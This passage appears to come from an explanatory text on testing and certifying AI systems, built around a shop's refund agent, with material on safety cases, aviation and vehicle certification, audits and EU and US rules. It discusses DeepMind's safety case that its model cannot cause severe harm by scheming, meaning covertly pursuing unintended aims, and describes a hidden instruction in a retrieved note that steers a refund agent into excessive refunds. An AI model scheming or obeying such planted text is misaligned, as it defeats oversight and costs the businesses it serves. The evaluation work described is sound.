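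Teams don't always work through the levels in order. For *How AI evaluation works in practice*, Fuletra and You (2026) interviewed organisations that build such products and found that they tend to start with whatever worries them most. Cliniva, a women's health provider, took a rough prototype of its chatbot straight to users because it first needed to know whether they wanted the chatbot. Intelehealth, which supports doctors who treat patients remotely, treats how much doctors edit or override the AI's suggestions as a sign of its quality and safety. The interviews don't show whether one order works better than another.

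### Evaluators inside the team

The shop's evaluator found the goodwill payments within a week because they could read the logs and talk to the refund staff. An outside tester with only the written policy might have marked the payments as correct.

This access makes the evaluator less independent. Patton writes that a traditional evaluator's credibility depends on independence, whereas a developmental evaluator supports the team's values and vision and earns credibility through mutual respect. Someone who helped choose the agent's new permissions has a reason to believe they work. In the USAID pilots, an administrator helped the evaluators stay objective, and one evaluator valued having someone to point out when things were getting personal. This is a sensible precaution, but an evaluator who belongs to the team is still not the independent third party that certification requires.

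The shop can divide the work between two people. The embedded evaluator keeps the logs, the regression tests and a record of every change. A separate certifier uses that record to decide what to test, then writes new cases and runs them on a fixed version of the agent. The certifier shouldn't rely on the regression tests alone, because the engineers have already adjusted the agent to pass them.

Keeping the version fixed is harder. The playbook's fourth level calls for a single frozen version or a limited number of versions, and ideally for external evaluators. Fuletra and You report that teams often find it impractical to evaluate AI as a fixed intervention over a long period, and they value evaluation more for guiding decisions than for certifying every layer. The playbook's stricter conditions matter more to a customer relying on a certificate than to a team choosing next week's change,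 because only the team can act on a rough signal and correct itself later.

Suppose the shop releases a new version every two weeks and certification takes six weeks. When the certificate arrives, the shop will be three versions ahead. It could keep customers on the certified version, but that delays improvements and works only if the supplier doesn't change the model unannounced. Such a change may have caused the drift in the job interviewer Zara. Or the certifier could approve some kinds of change in advance, provided that the agent still passes its regression tests. But this could let through a fault like the one with the goodwill payments. The new search program that caused it might well have been on the approved list, and no existing test covered the fault.

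AI companies face the same choice between access and independence. According to the news agency ANI, Anthropic committed in September 2026 to embedding outside evaluators, and OpenAI pledged to match the commitment. An evaluator who works inside a company but answers to someone else could in principle have both access and independence. METR's investigation of the Hugging Face incident is a small precedent, because METR reached its own view of the agents' motive, though within limits that OpenAI set.

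The new evaluators' independence will depend on who appoints and pays them and whether they can publish without the company's approval. They would also lose some independence if they helped design the safeguards they were judging. Their effect on safety depends on what the company must do with their findings. If an outside evaluator had seen the June alert at OpenAI and objected, the run could still have continued unless the company had already agreed to act on such objections.

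## Safety cases, audits and legal rules for whole systems

An outside evaluator's objection carries more weight if the company has already stated what it must show before launch. The company can state this in a *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Safety engineers often build one from claims, arguments and evidence. A *claim* is a statement that could be false, such as "the agent never pays more than €100 on an order without staff approval". The *evidence* may be a test result, a proof or a set of records, and the *argument* explains why it supports the claim. Reviewers look for *defeaters*, which are reasons to doubt the claim despite the evidence.

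### A safety case for the refund agent

Suppose 9,000 of the shop's 10,000 monthly refund requests are for €100 or less, so the agent can pay them without asking anyone. The shop wants to claim that wrong payments on these requests cost it no more than €5,000 a month on average, as long as customers are honest. A safety case could support this claim with three smaller ones.

| Claim | Evidence | Possible defeater |
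|---|---|---|
| The agent alone never pays more than €100 on one order | Component tests of the guardrail at amounts around the limit; an integration test that repeats a payment request after a timeout | The agent has another route to the payment service |
| At most 0.5% of these requests end in a wrong payment | System test on 600 complaints sampled from real ones, with no wrong payment | The sample left out a common kind of complaint |
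| The live agent is still the one the shop tested | A log of every setting; a weekly replay of fixed questions to the model | The supplier makes a change that the fixed questions don't reveal |

If none of 600 independent cases fails, the true failure rate could still be as high as 0.5 per cent at the 95 per cent confidence level. That would mean 45 wrong payments a month. The guardrail limits each to €100, so the average monthly loss would be at most €4,500.

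The shop needs both results to reach this figure. With the guardrail tests alone, it could rule out only losses above €900,000 a month. The system test alone puts a bound on how often the agent pays wrongly but not on how much it pays, because a test of 600 complaints can easily miss a rare and very expensive mistake. The limit also has to apply to the whole order. If it applied to each payment request separately, the argument would fail because a retry could refund the same item twice, as happened with the kettle.

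Fraud needs its own branch of the argument, with red-teaming as evidence.

### Engines and vehicle parts

Aviation regulators have long certified parts separately and then examined them again as part of the whole aircraft. Under Part 33 of the US federal aviation regulations, a manufacturer can have an engine certified on its own. The manufacturer must show, for example, that the engine can cope with birds flying into it, and must supply operating limits and installation instructions.

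An airliner's builder must use a certified engine, but it can't rely on the engine's certificate alone. Part 25 of the regulations requires the builder to follow the installation instructions and to check in flight for dangerous stalls and flameouts. It must also show that no single failure in the engine installation, and no probable combination of failures, would endanger the aircraft. The certificate still saves a lot of work, since the builder doesn't have to repeat the bird-ingestion tests.

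Carmakers have a similar arrangement in ISO 26262, the international standard for the safety of electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles. A supplier may develop a brake controller before it knows which car will use it. The standard's term for such a part is a *safety element out of context*. Each company is responsible for half of the assume-guarantee reasoning. The supplier writes down what it assumes about the car, for instance that another unit will cut the power within a certain time after a fault, and the carmaker has to confirm each assumption for its own vehicle. If an assumption doesn't hold, somebody has to work out the consequences and change either the part or the car.

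A shop that buys access to a language model gets much less help. Suppliers publish test results and usage policies, but nobody can yet write the equivalent of an installation manual, because the shop cannot confirm the important assumption that no text in the input will mislead the model. The model may also change after installation while keeping the same name.

In *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link*, Davis, Martin and Moon (2026) list three conditions that aerospace audits of integration normally meet. The auditors are independent, they follow a traceable process based on a standard, and they test each requirement at the level where it applies, so a requirement on the whole system needs a test of the whole system. AI audits often don't meet these conditions.

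These rules don't guarantee safety. Two Boeing 737 MAX 8 aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. Davis and colleagues describe both crashes as failures of integration. Boeing had not adequately reviewed an update to how the control software worked with the rest of the aircraft, and pilots had not been trained to counter the resulting errors. The regulations already required an assessment of the whole aircraft, so the lesson for AI is partly that people need to carry out such assessments well and repeat them when a part changes.

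### A safety case for an undefined object

In 2025 Google DeepMind published a safety case for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro. The top-level claim was that the model could not cause severe harm by *scheming*, which means covertly pursuing aims its developers didn't intend. DeepMind argued that a scheming model would need both the stealth of the most skilled people and a basic awareness of its own situation to cause such harm, so lacking either one would be enough to support the claim. Its evaluations indicated that the model fell short of these requirements.

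In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues examined this argument from outside the company. Six people worked on it for about a day a week over three months. They had little contact with DeepMind, which clarified the intent of the main claim before the review and could comment on a draft.

One of their questions was whether DeepMind's term "AI model" meant the language model alone or also included scaffolds, long-term memory, tools and guardrails. The published case does not describe the system in a way that would settle this.

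Whether the safety claim covers only the language model or the complete system affects what the evaluations can prove. An argument from inability needs an upper limit on what the AI can do, and a better scaffold may raise that limit. A model with long-term memory might carry a plan from one session to the next, and one with access to company software has an opportunity to sabotage it. If the claim covers only the language model, the evaluations may fit it quite well, but DeepMind's staff would be using a system that the claim doesn't cover. If the claim covers the complete system, the evaluators needed to test that system with the tools and accumulated information it would have in use.

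DeepMind described the use as "internal deployment", but Barrett and colleagues also couldn't tell whether this meant a few research teams or all of Google, with its roughly 185,000 employees and products such as Android and Gmail. The safety case didn't define severe harm either, so the reviewers chose their own threshold: losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties from a single incident.

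They also questioned whether severe harm requires exceptional stealth. As counter-examples, they cited a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike, which crashed 8.5 million Windows computers in July 2024, and a software error at the trading firm Knight Capital, which lost more than $460 million in 45 minutes in 2012. CrowdStrike is the better example because its update caused an estimated $2 billion or more in losses in the UK alone, while the Knight Capital loss is below the reviewers' own $1 billion threshold. The CrowdStrike case shows that a single bad change can pass ordinary checks and do enormous damage, but because it was an accident, it can't show how well people would detect deliberate sabotage.

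The reviewers judged that the evaluations moderately supported the claim that the model lacked top-level stealth on DeepMind's test tasks, but only weakly supported the claim that it would lack such stealth in use. They reached the same verdict on situational awareness.

Barrett and colleagues judged the case by the standards for a launch decision, although they couldn't establish whether DeepMind had used it for one or had written it as research. Their criticisms are much more serious if it was used for a launch. They also praised the case as unusually explicit. The missing definitions were easy to notice partly because DeepMind had published its argument, which reviewers couldn't have examined if the company had published only test scores.

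The review may be hard to repeat as often as software changes, but a review with more cooperation could be faster. Much of the work went into reconstructing information that DeepMind could have supplied, such as a description of the system and the ways it might cause harm.

### What auditors examine

Davis and colleagues searched for audits that examine how the parts of AI systems fit with each other and with their surroundings. They screened 4,259 documents and kept 58. About two-thirds of these propose or outline a method without applying an existing one, and only 17 of the 58 concern general-purpose, generative or multi-modal AI.

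The review identifies three places where an auditor can look for integration faults, which correspond to different parts of the refund agent's work:

- **Between components.** The auditor could check that the policy passage fetched by the search program reaches the model complete.
- **Between the system and its environment.** The auditor could find out whether staff read large claims before approving them.
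- **Between several AI systems.** The auditor could ask what happens to the agent when the model's supplier changes or withdraws its service.

Belo, an Argentine financial technology company, had a fault of the last type when it lost access to Anthropic's Claude without warning, which disrupted more than 60 accounts. No benchmark score would have predicted this, because the model's quality did not cause it.

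Many of the 58 documents still rely on measures of the model. Davis and colleagues cite an audit that was described as covering systems that classify skin cancer but measured only the model's performance. Few documents considered qualities specific to integration. Six considered whether connected parts were compatible, five whether a process included everything it needed, and four whether somebody had clear authority to oversee decisions.

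The November 2024 search excluded formal ISO and IEEE standards and benchmarks that didn't mention auditing. It therefore misses most of the recent experiments on agents and can't show how much integration testing companies do under another name.

The same paper repeats the statistic that 57.3 per cent of responsible-AI measures target the model and only 3 per cent the full system. These figures come from *Measuring What Matters*, a review of 791 measures of ethical principles such as fairness and privacy, so they may apply less widely than they appear to. Of the 791 measures, 453 assess the model, which gives the 57.3 per cent. The review's breakdown by type of harm implies about 22 full-system measures, or 2.8 per cent, which is consistent with the 3 per cent figure.

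Fifteen of those 22 concern sustainability, for example by adding up the energy a system uses, and have little to do with safety as a certifier would understand it. That leaves about seven others among the 791.

The figure is good evidence of a gap in the research literature, but not of how companies test products today. *Responsible AI measures dataset for ethics evaluation of AI systems* (Rismani, Davis and colleagues, 2025) takes its measures from 257 computing papers published between 2011 and 2023, before most current agents existed. The team also excluded robots and self-driving cars, which are obvious candidates for testing as complete machines, so the share for AI as a whole may have been higher. One measure can count under several components, so the 57.3 per cent includes measures that also assess a model's output or data.

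Two other results from the review matter more for certification. Only 27 per cent of the measures came with an explicit criterion for interpreting the result, and few of the papers that gave one discussed where to set a threshold. None of the papers traced a measurement of one component to harm that users later experienced, so a certifier who wanted to infer the refund agent's error rate from such a measurement would have no worked example to follow.

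Practitioners also notice dependencies that researchers leave out. In *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing*, Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues (2026) drew 43 requirements for robustness audits from 74 publications and asked 128 practitioners to rate them. The practitioners supported nearly all of them, and their feedback led to a 44th, on external components and supply chains. The ratings show what practitioners consider relevant, but nobody has yet tested whether audits that follow the list find more faults.

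The AI Verify Foundation's Global AI Assurance Pilot paired companies with specialist testers to test finished applications. Participants found that the context of use should decide which risks to test, and that they had to create test data because suitable data rarely existed in advance. They also found that looking only at final outputs could be insufficient, and that checks inside the application helped to locate faults. Language models were useful as judges if people carefully designed and checked their grading.

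This experience supports using component and system tests together, for the same practical reason as in the refund agent's safety case. It doesn't show how common faults are, because each pair tested a different application for different risks, and the participants had volunteered.

Some people want certificates to cover benefits as well as risks. Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues (2026) argue in *Closing the AI Trust Gap*, a Digital Trust Council paper, that buyers can't tell careful companies from those that only claim to be careful. Publishing more doesn't solve this, because a company that documents its weaknesses reveals them to competitors and future opponents in court, while a silent rival avoids this disadvantage. An independent certifier could examine the weaknesses and publish a verdict.

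Their proposal would require evidence of good results in real use. For the refund agent, this might mean showing that customers get correct refunds sooner than before. Buyers want this evidence, but the trials needed to produce it may take longer than the tested version stays in use. Buyers would learn less from a certificate that covered only wrong payments, but a certifier could issue it before the product changed.

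### Legal duties for models and systems

The EU AI Act sets separate rules for models and systems. A provider of a general-purpose model has to document it and give companies that build on it the information they need. If the model is powerful enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk, the provider must also reduce the risks, report serious incidents and evaluate the model, including with adversarial tests.

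The strictest rules for systems depend on their purpose. The provider of a *high-risk* system, such as one that screens job applicants, must test it before launch against measures and thresholds set in advance, and monitor it afterwards. Owotogbe and colleagues point to Article 15, which requires such systems to achieve appropriate accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Violations can bring fines of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For many kinds of high-risk system, however, the provider may carry out the required assessment itself, without certification by a third party.

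Papakonstantinou and colleagues write that the high-risk duties start in August 2026, but the EU has since postponed them. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), they now start on 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system.

Davis and colleagues criticise the Act's emphasis on models. They mention only two duties that apply directly to general-purpose *systems*: marking outputs as artificially generated and cooperating with the authorities. This is a fair description for a general chatbot, but it could mislead someone building a specialised product. A general-purpose model inside a recruitment tool becomes part of a high-risk system, so the duties for high-risk systems apply. The refund agent would probably not count as high-risk, so any certificate for it would be voluntary.

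The EU's voluntary *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, published in July 2025, brings model tests closer to system tests. In its safety and security chapter, providers of models with systemic risk commit to using up-to-date elicitation methods, including suitable scaffolds and tools, so that a weak test set-up doesn't hide what the model can do. The set-up should match what realistic misusers could build and how the provider expects people to use the model, with equivalent scaffolds and tool access.

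This makes the model evaluation more realistic, but it can't replace a test of the shop's agent. The provider can test the model with a few typical scaffolds, while its customers build thousands of different ones. The evaluation's purpose is to find systemic risks, such as help with serious cyberattacks, so an evaluator could follow the Code faithfully without learning anything about how the shop's agent handles refunds.

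US federal agencies have duties that are closer to system testing. *The Law of Evaluation* (Ho, Martin and Tagal, 2026) describes rules from the Office of Management and Budget, which oversees how agencies carry out the president's policies. Agencies that use "high-impact" AI must test it before launch under conditions that reflect real use. They must also assess its effects, have an independent reviewer within the agency look for gaps in that assessment, and keep monitoring the system. Because the reviewer works for the same agency, this too is weaker than third-party certification.

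Agencies must also make sure that their contracts let them test what they buy. Ho and colleagues give the example of a law school that nearly accepted a generative AI platform licence that forbade any "test or review" of the product. The school had experts in AI governance and a standing AI committee, but got the clause removed only in last-minute negotiations. The federal rules wouldn't protect the shop, which would have to check its supplier's terms before planning a system test.

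### Expiry and retesting

All these assessments go out of date when the system changes. *R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026) proposes a way to decide which evidence to discard. Each test result has a *configuration pin*, which is a record of the exact configuration tested. It also has a review date, an optional expiry date, and a record of how strongly the result depends on each part of the system. Permission to operate ends, at the latest, when the evidence supporting it is no longer valid.

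When something changes, the response depends on the size of the change and the strength of the dependence:

| Dependence on the changed part | Patch | Minor change | Major change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | Review | Retest | Invalid |
| Relevant | No effect | Review | Retest |
| Peripheral | No effect | No effect | Review |

In a review, a person confirms that the evidence still holds. Evidence marked for a retest can support an existing permission until a deadline, but it cannot support a new permission. Invalid evidence no longer supports the claim.

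This could save the shop a lot of testing. If it rewrites one sentence in the agent's instructions, it may need to retest the agent's answers but not whether the guardrail reads prices correctly. But it is hard to know what each result depends on, as Srivastava's own example shows.

His example also uses a refund agent, with invented data. A hidden instruction in a retrieved note makes the agent request an excessive refund in 3 of 20 scenarios. The company adds a control outside the model that should reject such requests whatever the model produces, and it blocks all 60 forced attempts. Under the method, this evidence is no longer valid after a major change of model.

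That seems too strict. If the control really works independently of the model, a new model shouldn't make much difference to the evidence. The result follows from listing the model as a critical dependency. Overlooking a dependency would be more dangerous, because the engineer would keep relying on an outdated test. The method guards against records that list no dependencies, but not against records that omit a critical one.

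Small changes can also add up. A shop that made a minor wording change every two weeks could make 26 in a year, and the table might allow each one without a retest. Srivastava acknowledges that the method doesn't handle this and suggests that organisations set a limit on accumulated changes. He also presents the method as an untested proposal and lists seven hypotheses for others to test, including that it leads to better decisions and that teams can keep such detailed records at a reasonable cost.

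US medical regulation has a more established way to handle planned changes. Since 2022, the law has allowed a manufacturer to agree a *predetermined change control plan* with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). In its guidance for devices with AI, the FDA asks for a description of the planned changes, a protocol for developing and testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. Once the FDA has authorised the plan along with the device, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application if it follows the protocol. The EU AI Act has a comparable rule for high-risk systems that continue to learn after launch. Changes that the provider planned and documented at the first assessment don't require a new one.

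A certifier could offer the shop the same arrangement, but much would depend on which tests the protocol included. The search program that led to the unauthorised goodwill payments would have passed a protocol that checked only how often a new program finds the right policy passage.

A better protocol would also run the complete agent on the shop's 200 recorded complaints, once with the old search program and once with the new one, and have someone check every payment that differed. In the week the evaluator discovered the problem, the new search program handled roughly 1,150 live requests, and 16 of them led to refunds for items more than a year old. If the recorded complaints resembled the live ones, the chance that 200 of them would include at least one such case is 1 − (1 − 16/1,150)²⁰⁰, or about 94 per cent.
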